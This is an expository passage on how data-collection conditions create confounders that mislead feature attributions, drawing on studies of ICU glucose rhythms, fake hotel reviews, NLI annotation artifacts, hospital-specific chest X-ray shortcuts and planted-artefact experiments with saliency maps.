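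An invented example shows how this produces a rhythm. One patient has a steady glucose level of 7 mmol/L, and a nurse measures it once a day, at 6 am. Another has a steady level of 11, and a nurse measures it every four hours, including at 6 am. The average of all 6 am readings is 9, and the average at every other measured hour is 11, even though neither patient's glucose changed. A time-weighted average corrects for this by counting each reading for all the hours until the next one. The first patient then counts as 7 throughout the day, and the average is 9 at every hour. When Vogelzang and colleagues used time-weighted averages on real patients, the effect of the hour became much weaker.

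The body clock could still have had an effect. Hiemstra, Stenvers and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Daily variation in blood glucose levels during continuous enteral nutrition*, using 207,647 measurements from 6,929 intensive-care patients at another Boston hospital. They used only readings taken during tube feeding, which removes mealtimes as an explanation. They also adjusted for age, sex, diabetes, the rate of carbohydrate delivery, and treatment with insulin, dextrose and steroids. Glucose still peaked at 9.6 mmol/L at 10 a.m. and fell to 8.6 mmol/L at 2 a.m. The pattern persisted in the subgroups they examined, including those with different sampling frequencies.

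Hiemstra and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on the same data and computed Shapley values for the time of day, which showed a similar pattern. As in the site and sleep worlds, these values cannot show what causes the pattern. The evidence for a biological cause comes from restricting the analysis to tube feeding and from the treatment columns, which made it possible to rule out some alternatives.

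Hiemstra and colleagues conclude that the variation is intrinsic to the body, a somewhat stronger claim than their data can establish. Kervezee and colleagues list noise, artificial light and physical therapy among the hospital routines that may impose a daily rhythm on patients, and the adjusted model included none of these. Hiemstra and colleagues also describe an experiment that gives better evidence that the hour can matter. Researchers randomly assigned adults without known diabetes to a morning or an afternoon blood test, which breaks the link between a person's health and the hour of the test. Glucose was lower in the afternoon, even though the afternoon group had fasted for less time. The participants were not intensive-care patients, however, so the size of the biological effect in intensive care is still unknown.

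### How much of a prediction comes from the pattern of testing

Sicker patients have more data in their health records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in New York. To measure health independently of how full the record was, they used the grade that anaesthetists assign after assessing a patient in person. Over the preceding year, patients whose illness was a constant threat to life had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission. For medication orders, the ratio was 6.85.

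This has two consequences for someone reading an attribution. If a model's inputs show how often staff tested a patient, the model can use that as a measure of illness. Researchers also often keep only patients with enough data, which introduces a selection effect because healthy patients drop out of the dataset.

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to a modern model's predictions. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a hospital in Munich. The model used 10 to 30 days of results from 39 routine tests to predict which of 162 complications doctors would newly record within two years.

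The researchers tried to keep the pattern of testing out of the main model's inputs. They left out specialised tests, which doctors order when they suspect a specific problem, and averaged the results of repeat tests from the same day. A separate model filled in every missing value, so the inputs did not show which tests staff had run on a given day. They still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

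The full model reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned reached 0.649, which is nearly two thirds of the way from guessing (0.5) to the full model. When the researchers scrambled which value belonged to which test but kept the total amount of testing the same, performance fell to 0.57.

Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the predictions rest on the identity and values of the tests rather than on ordering. The scrambling result shows that the full model needs the values, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the testing pattern, since badly scrambled values could drown out whatever the model had learned from it. The figure of 0.649 measures how well the pattern predicts by itself. It doesn't mean that two thirds of the full model's performance comes from the pattern. Sicker patients have more tests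 and also more abnormal results, so the two sources of information overlap, and a model with access to both may rely mostly on the values.

A blood test shortly before a diagnosis may already be part of the work-up for it. If a doctor suspects kidney disease and orders tests, the model then predicts a disease the doctor already suspected. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation without complications recorded in the first 90 days. Performance stayed the same for deaths and fell by about 0.03 to 0.06 for the other groups of complications. So suspicion just before a diagnosis can account for only a modest part of the signal, but chronically ill patients may have frequent tests for years, which this exclusion would not address.

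The researchers also performed a form of feature attribution by blanking out one test at a time and recording how far performance fell. Blanking out glucose hurt the prediction of type 2 diabetes most, and blanking out an estimate of kidney filtration hurt the prediction of kidney disease most, as a doctor would expect. Surprisingly, blanking out the neutrophil count, which measures the white blood cells that fight bacteria, had no measurable effect on the prediction of bacterial infections. Lübberstedt and colleagues think that over two years general frailty matters more than a temporary shortage of these cells. That is reasonable, but the way the hospital collected the data may be a simpler explanation. Neutrophils belong to the differential blood count, and such values were available for only about 12% of the measurement days, compared with 86% for creatinine, a kidney marker. The model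 that filled in missing values supplied the rest. The zero score for neutrophils might therefore reflect how rarely staff measured them. Lübberstedt and colleagues warn that the scores depend on how often the hospital ran each test and should not be taken as the intrinsic importance of a marker.

### Why "Chicago" signals a fake review

In text datasets, the collection condition is often the instruction that writers received. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) used 400 truthful and 400 fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and all the reviews were favourable. The truthful reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor. For the fake ones, the researchers paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They gave each worker a hotel's name and website, and asked the worker to imagine working in its marketing department and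 having to write a customer review for the boss.

A classifier based on words and word pairs told fake reviews from genuine ones with almost 90% accuracy, while the best of three human judges reached about 62%. One of the strongest signs of a fake review was the word "Chicago". Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked why in the title of their paper, *"Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?"*.

The highlighted word may reflect the writers' assignment rather than, as a reader might suppose, an attempt by liars to sound authentic by naming places. The paid writers had probably never stayed at the hotel and had little to go on besides its name, its website and the city. A real guest who posts on the page of a Chicago hotel has no need to say where it is. Ott and colleagues offered a psychological account of the classifier's other words. Truthful reviews contained more words such as "bathroom", "floor" and "small",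 which fits earlier findings that liars have trouble inventing spatial detail. But if the writers lacked detail because they had never seen the hotel, the pattern reflects ignorance of the hotel and would not help detect a well-informed liar, such as a hotel employee who writes fake reviews.

The dataset cannot separate the effects of lying from those of the writing assignment, because all the fake reviews came from paid writers and all the truthful ones came from TripAdvisor. Adding a column for the source would not help, since it would duplicate the label. Separating the two effects would require honest reviews by the same paid writers, or fake reviews by people with their own reasons to lie.

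Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) came closer to the latter in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*. They applied the same kind of word-based classifier to reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, and it was only about 68% accurate. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because Yelp's filter is secret and surely makes mistakes. Still, we would expect this result if much of the earlier accuracy came from how the earlier researchers had obtained their fakes.

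Lai and colleagues used an extended version of the Chicago dataset to teach people the classifier's patterns, and the tutorials improved their accuracy. But the participants practised and were tested on reviews from the same collection, so they may have become better at spotting lies or only at recognising reviews written for a Mechanical Turk assignment.

### Half of a sentence pair

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To build the Stanford dataset SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The workers therefore wrote each sentence to fit a label chosen in advance.

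People who have to write many false sentences find quick ways to do it. Given a caption about a man playing the guitar, a worker could write that nobody is playing music or that the man is sleeping. If the caption mentions a dog, the worker can change "dog" to "cat". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" all signal contradiction in SNLI. True sentences tended to use general words such as "outdoors" and "animal", which remain safe whatever else is in the picture.

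The researchers then trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. Because the label describes a relation between the two sentences, the second sentence alone should be almost no help in predicting it. The classifier was right for about 67% of the SNLI pairs, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it was right for about 53%, compared with a baseline of 35%. This is a negative control, a test on a target or input that should show no signal, so any signal found reveals a confounder.

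A saliency map that highlights "nobody" in a correctly labelled contradiction does not show whether the model compared the two sentences. "Nobody is playing music" does contradict a caption about a guitarist, and the model may have relied on that word, but it might have given the same answer for a caption about an empty street. Gururangan and colleagues also tested three stronger models, which read both sentences, on the SNLI pairs that the classifier that read only one sentence got wrong. Their accuracy was about 14 or 15 points lower on those pairs than on the full test set, so these models had probably picked up some of the same cues.

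After 2018, researchers changed how they collected the data. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues had crowdworkers write sentences that a strong model would misclassify. A worker who relied on "nobody" would usually fail, because the model had already learned that cue. Models trained on the new data but shown only the second sentence still scored roughly 40% to 50%, compared with about 33% for guessing. In the two later and harder rounds, a model that read both sentences did only a few points better, mainly because the pairs were difficult for it. The new method weakened the cues without removing them. It also introduced a new collection condition, since the pairs that survive depend on the weaknesses of the particular model used to collect them.

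*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared the usual instructions with four alternatives, collecting 8,500 training examples under each. All four alternatives reduced the cues, especially those that had workers edit an existing sentence instead of writing one from scratch. Because the researchers changed the instructions themselves, this is fairly direct evidence that the usual instructions had been producing the cues. But models trained on the new data did no better when transferred to other tasks, so cleaner data may make an attribution easier to interpret without making the model more useful.

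### From datasets to readers

These re-analyses show that a collection process can carry a great deal of signal, sometimes more than the measurements themselves. They provide much less evidence about how often users of a deployed model draw the wrong conclusion from its attributions. Agniel and colleagues did not show anyone an attribution, and Gururangan and colleagues did not test whether readers misunderstood "nobody". A hospital may leave the hour out of its model, or an experienced nurse may see it highlighted and know at once what it means. Calculating an error rate would require a sample of deployed models, a record of what their users concluded, and independent knowledge of the true causes.

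The known cases are also unrepresentative. "Chicago" attracted attention because it is an odd sign of lying, and the asthma rule did because it contradicted medical knowledge. When a collection condition favours a feature that experts already expect to matter, researchers have little reason to re-analyse the data.

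## Re-analyses of medical images

Columns in a table have names, so a reader can at least ask why a column called "hour" predicts death. A saliency map of an X-ray only highlights pixels, and the reader has to work out which property of the highlighted region changed the prediction. The region may contain signs of disease, but its brightness, sharpness and noise also depend on the machine and on the software that stored the image. If the highlighted region is the organ a doctor would examine, the reader has little reason to suspect that the machine affected the prediction.

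Suppose that healthy lungs have an average brightness of 100 on a clinic's scanner. Pneumonia raises this evenly by 20, because fluid looks white on an X-ray, and the scanner on the ward makes every image 20 points brighter. A model that uses only the average brightness of the lungs then gives the same prediction for a healthy patient on the ward and a patient with pneumonia at the clinic, since both have lungs at 120. Both also get the same saliency map, which highlights the lungs. The map correctly shows what the model uses, but a reader who concludes that the model has detected pneumonia is wrong about the healthy patient, whose lungs look brighter because of the scanner.

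### Hospitals with different rates of disease

Differences between real scanners are harder to describe than a fixed difference in brightness, but a neural network can detect them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much such differences can add to a model's apparent skill. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

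The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Sicker patients probably account for part of the gap, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines that staff bring to people too ill to travel to the radiology department. The labelling also contributed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

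The researchers trained one model on each of the two larger collections and one on both together. These are the areas under the ROC curve:

| Training images | New images from the same source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A pneumonia detector trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai seemed much better than detectors trained on one hospital's images, but only when the test mixed patients from the two hospitals. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the single-hospital detectors. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score well without using the images. Zech and colleagues calculated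 that this ranking would score 0.861.

The joint model did no worse in Indiana than the other two. The site signal inflated its score on familiar hospitals, but there is no evidence here that it harmed the detector elsewhere. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all the Indiana figures are imprecise.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five new datasets, each with 10,000 patients from either hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

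| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Both hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at the training hospitals, regardless of which had more disease. Because the researchers controlled the rates, this is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The fall in the Indiana column suggests that the shortcut also made the models learn less about pneumonia, but the confidence intervals there overlap.

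### When the source and the label coincide

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so the rate of COVID-19 was 100% in one source and 0% in the other. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, the negative images for most published detectors came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could classify nearly every image correctly by recognising a child's chest.

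DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. In such a dataset, every systematic difference between the two sources, such as the machines or the file compression, predicts the label perfectly. As with the Chicago hotel reviews, recording the source would not help, because it would duplicate the label.

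DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. The positives were 408 X-rays from an online repository, and the negatives came from the NIH's 112,120 images. Contributors to the online repository had cut most of its X-rays out of figures in scientific articles. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from two repositories in the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the first dataset performed very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images.

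The models trained on the Spanish images also performed well on test images from their own dataset and poorly on images from other sources. DeGrave and colleagues had expected a dataset from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts, but it had the same main defect as the first dataset, because all its positives came from one repository and all its negatives from another. One repository covered a single hospital and the other covered several, and their images dated from different periods.

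A model can also do badly at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. Journals print X-rays that show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish images were labeled positive from a laboratory test alone, so they may have been harder to classify. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

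A dataset that draws both kinds of patients from many hospitals avoids the worst case. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published model designs on images from 25 British hospital centres. The models performed adequately on British patients, about as well as radiologists, but poorly on patients from a hospital in Granada. It is uncertain whether shortcuts explain that drop, because the Granada set contained only hand-picked, pre-cropped images from one type of scanner. Collection and label were also still linked in the British data, because Harkness and colleagues automatically labelled all images from before 2019 as negative. Anything in an image that reveals its age therefore also predicts the label.

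### Shortcuts that a map can expose

DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps for their detectors with a method closely related to integrated gradients. Some of the highlighting fell on the lungs, but much of it fell on arrows left over from the journal figures and on laterality markers, the letters or tokens technicians place in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side. In one COVID-19 image, the strongest highlighting was in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

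These maps exposed the problem because the shortcuts were separate from any signs of disease in the image, and a printed letter is clearly not a symptom. The researchers also averaged the images from each repository and found that the style and position of the markers differed between sources. This comparison identified the collection condition, which the maps alone would not have revealed.

They then edited images to test whether the markers affected the model's predictions. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised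 the predicted odds about 700-fold. These are single examples and concern only what the model uses, but they are much better evidence of that than an attribution map.

The researchers also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and another to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers and altered the brightness of the image borders. The detectors nearly always classified an altered image as belonging to its new class. Together, the changes were enough to reverse a prediction, but this result doesn't show how much each one contributed, because a generator learns whatever distinguishes the two collections and a detector may need only some of those differences.

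Other highlighted regions were harder to interpret. The maps often marked the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these regions reflect how patients were positioned and which side the X-ray beam entered from. That is plausible, but the reader has to infer the condition because the diaphragm, unlike a printed arrow, is a normal part of a chest X-ray.

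Zech and colleagues' heatmaps also highlighted a marker, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. The heatmaps came from a network trained to predict the hospital, so they show that the token identifies the hospital but not that the pneumonia models relied on it.

Medical devices are another kind of shortcut that a map can expose. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to explain a model that detects enlarged hearts, and the highlighting covered pacemakers as well as the heart itself. A doctor can see at once that a pacemaker predicts heart disease but does not cause an enlarged heart. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous example, in which a model learns to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. In an emergency department, such a model could miss patients who have not yet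 received a tube. It might still do well at other hospitals, because doctors there use chest tubes too.

### Signals spread over the whole image

Zech and colleagues found that cropping out the markers exposed by the maps would probably not solve the problem. Their network named the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It divided each image into a grid of 49 cells, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% confidence. Each cell in the last layer of such a network draws on a wide area of the image, so some of that confidence may have come from the markers. The result is still consistent with a signal that covers most of the image, such as the effect of the machine or of image compression.

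Using images from only one hospital does not remove such signals. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set came from a ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The network's result gave the researchers a reason to look through the images by hand, and they found differences nobody had thought of before. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

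Some of the same researchers then asked how far a disease detector could depend on conditions of this kind. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had data on patients, such as age, weight and recent falls, and on hospital processes, such as the scanner, the date and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

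An image model predicted all 19 of these variables better than chance. It identified the scanner model almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 1.00, and predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only the hospital-process variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

The researchers then tested the fracture model on groups of patients in which the other variables no longer predicted a fracture. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and chose about as many without one, matching them ever more closely:

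| How the researchers chose patients without a fracture | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than guessing. An analyst who had matched only on age and sex, as some studies do, would have found nothing wrong.

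The design of the model helps explain this result. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers compressed to ten. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A fracture can be a thin line in a large picture, and the researchers had shrunk each image to 299 by 299 pixels. The compression may therefore have kept information about the scanner and lost information about the fracture, leaving the model little to learn from except confounders.

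Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to the results of a better detector, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, and it scored 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched patients. This model first located the hip joint and then examined it at a much higher resolution. Its training data included about twice as many images and a larger share of fractures, and all the patients came from emergency departments. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables for matching, so the test was less strict than the one at Mount Sinai. Still, a score of 0.99 makes a large contribution from confounders unlikely, and the comparison shows that a model can learn the disease itself from ordinary hospital data.

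Badgeley and colleagues also point out that doctors who use such a model may count the same information twice. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence, although the score already reflects the kind of patient and scanner. In a simulation, combining an image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave 0.84, whereas a model trained on both together reached 0.86. The difference is small, but a doctor looking at a saliency map over the hip cannot notice the overlap.

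The hip study is also relevant to large pretrained models, which researchers train once on many images and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers applied a network trained only on photographs to X-rays, and the scanner was the greatest source of variation in its output, even though nobody had trained the network to recognise scanners. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for finding shortcuts in the internal representations of medical-imaging models, warns that a shortcut in a pretrained model can carry over to every task that builds on it. A hospital that adapts such a model to its own patients may never have seen the images from which the shortcut came, and would then have no record of the conditions behind it.

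An adapted model will not necessarily use a site signal that is present. It depends on whether the site predicts the label in the new data, as it did in the unbalanced datasets of Zech and colleagues but not in the balanced one. The presence of a signal is easily confused with its ability to predict the label. *SHORTKIT-ML*, for example, cites the hip study as evidence that the scanner predicts fracture labels with perfect accuracy, but the perfect score was for recognising the scanner.

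### Hiding the organ

Blacking out the organ is one way to look for a signal that lies both inside and outside it. Sourget and colleagues did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Valencia collection that DeGrave and colleagues used for their Spanish negatives. They trained separate models on full images, images with the lungs hidden, and images showing only the lungs. For each kind of masking, one version followed the outline of the lungs and another used a rectangular box.

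With the whole box around the lungs blacked out, models could still detect all five conditions in the study. The lowest area under the ROC curve was 0.74, for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. A model trained on full images did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else.

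The location of the signs of disease could explain some of this. An enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are hidden, and a tight lung mask can exclude an effusion, which is fluid that collects around the lungs. To check whether useful signs remained, Sourget and colleagues showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images with hidden lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The models were therefore probably using something that a doctor would not consider a sign of disease, although the resident saw few images of each kind and was not told the direction of the beam.

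The researchers also tested their models on NIH images, where those trained without the boxed region scored only 0.52 to 0.58. These low scores would fit models that had learned conditions specific to Valencia. But the NIH images were unmasked, and models trained on images without lungs may do badly on images with lungs for that reason alone.

Shapley values were of limited help in finding the cause. When the lungs were hidden, they highlighted parts of the image edge for no reason the researchers could see. Sourget and colleagues note that the method explains one image at a time and may miss noise that a scanner adds everywhere. In such a case, a reader can tell that something is wrong but not which data-collection condition is responsible.

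### A plausible map of the eye

The same study includes a case in which the map looked right. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the size of the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc, with that of the whole disc. Sourget and colleagues trained models on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 eye photographs taken with three types of camera.

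In the masking tests, models given only the optic disc scored 0.78, and models given full images scored 0.68. With the disc hidden, the score fell to 0.58, or to 0.44 if a box covered the surrounding area as well. The Shapley values also highlighted the disc. They marked the edges of the photograph too, where one camera adds text and another crops the picture, but most readers would probably have been satisfied that the model was using the right part of the image to detect glaucoma.

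The researchers then resized the mask to show a larger area around the disc, but only in the glaucoma images. Even the smallest enlargement they tried raised the disc-only model's score to a perfect 1.0. The model had evidently learned to associate a larger visible area with glaucoma. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease, because the diagnosis depends on the disc's proportion to the cup. A map over the disc looks the same whether a model has learned the proportion or the size.

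This is good evidence about a model trained on masked images, where the size of the window is unusually easy to detect, but weaker evidence about the model trained on full photographs, where the disc has no artificial border. Sourget and colleagues therefore treat it as a reason to doubt the full model rather than as proof that it uses disc size.

The source of the association between disc size and label is also unclear. Sourget and colleagues mention that doctors tend to mistake large healthy discs for glaucoma and to miss the disease in small ones. If the five experts who labelled the photographs shared this tendency, the model may have learned it from their labels. The error would be worse for groups of people whose discs are typically larger or smaller than those in the dataset.

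### Beer, beans and race

The doubt about the eye model arose only because somebody ran an extra test on a result that already made sense. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) instead chose labels for which no map could make sense. They trained small neural networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The area under the ROC curve was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

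This works as a negative control, because a knee should not show whether the patient eats beans. The researchers traced the models' success to several confounders in the images. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, a statement from their hospital, Dartmouth Health, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If people at one site drink less beer than people at another, a model that recognises the site can use it to predict who drinks beer.

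The control is less clean for beer than for beans because men tend to drink more beer than women and have larger knees. Some of the signal could therefore come from the patients' bodies and would remain if the scanner changed. This sex difference would still be a confounder, but not a condition of data collection.

The statement also includes knee X-rays overlaid with saliency maps from the bean model. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper about the language people use for AI, calls these maps spurious. The maps may well show correctly which parts of the image the model used, but nobody believes the link they suggest between beans and the knee joint. If the label had been a disease possibly connected to the knee, a score of 0.73 and a highlighted joint could have been mistaken for a discovery. Hill and colleagues therefore want stronger evidence from anyone who claims to have found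 a new medical trait in images with such a network.

Hill and colleagues report that the problem cannot be solved simply by removing or adjusting the relevant image features before training. According to Dartmouth Health, their attempts were only marginally successful, because a model that could no longer use one hidden pattern learned another. It could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Correcting for known confounders is therefore a poor safeguard, because a model can still use ones that nobody has thought of.

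Models can also recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* tested some obvious physical explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.55, and image models still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar body mass index. For mammograms, age and breast density together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a model given the image. These tests rule out a few properties of the body as the main explanation, but they do not address how hospitals took the images.

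*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the settings used to take an X-ray contribute to AI models' ability to recognize a patient's race from the image. That could happen if, for example, patients of one race are more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. The settings would then carry information about race, and a reader who saw a saliency map highlight the ribs might look for a difference in the ribs. The finding does not rule out that anatomy also contributes.

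The study also reports that reducing the effect of these settings lowered underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy, so that a person who needs treatment gets none. A reader who attributed the bias to anatomy would have had no reason to try changing how the model handles the machine's settings.

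## Experiments with planted confounders

Hill and colleagues could be confident that a knee X-ray contains no information about refried beans, but they could not list everything their model used instead. Re-analyses usually leave such doubts because the researchers did not control how the data arose. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a confounder. They add an artificial mark, such as a logo in a corner, to the images of one class and train a model on the resulting dataset. They then know why the mark predicts the label, and can test whether the model relies on it by adding it to other images and checking whether the predictions change.

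In data collected outside the laboratory, the confounder might be a photographer who signs every picture and mostly photographs dogs. In an experiment, the researchers choose which images get the signature based on the label. The causal structure differs, but the training data contain the same association between signature and label.

These experiments can distinguish a wrong attribution from a correct one that a reader misunderstands. Suppose researchers paste a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of young children, and a saliency map highlights the tag. If the model ignores the tag, the map is wrong, and deleting every tag will not change the model's behaviour. If the model uses the tag, the map is right, but a reader who concludes that this hospital treats many young children has misread it, because the tag predicts age only because researchers pasted it on those X-rays. The earlier sections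 were mostly about misreadings of attributions assumed to be correct.

### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known evidence that saliency maps can expose a shortcut comes from a confounder that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network and an older type of classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The older classifier was based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of many small image patches. Both models recognised horses accurately.

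The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output and passes it back through the model, dividing it among the inputs at each step, until every pixel $p$ has a score $R_p$. The scores add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

For some horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag named the source of the picture. When the researchers looked through the collection, they found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tags were distinctive of that class, which nobody had noticed before.

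Cutting the tag out of the pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that they showed a horse, but had almost no effect on the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" strategy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

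The edits are strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. The map helped by drawing attention to the corner. Judging how far to trust maps in general also requires knowing how often they highlight a tag that the model doesn't use, and how often they fail to highlight a shortcut that it does.

### Artefacts that the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of error in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

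They used three image collections: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they altered the training images of a single class by pasting on a tag reading "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or slightly blurring the background. They call the tag and stripes visible and the blur non-visible.

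Planting an artefact does not guarantee that a model will use it, so they measured reliance directly. They took images that lacked the artefact $c$ and that the model did not assign to the altered class $j$, added the artefact, and counted how often the model switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. Normal models therefore don't rely heavily on the three artefacts, but Adebayo and colleagues note that the original data could contain other shortcuts.

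They tested four attribution methods. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The other two were integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

To score the maps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity between two images. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. If a spurious model gets an image with the artefact, the ideal map highlights the artefact and nothing else. The table gives the similarity between this ideal and the maps from integrated gradients:

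| Images | Tag, model relies on it | Tag, model does not rely on it | Blur, model relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

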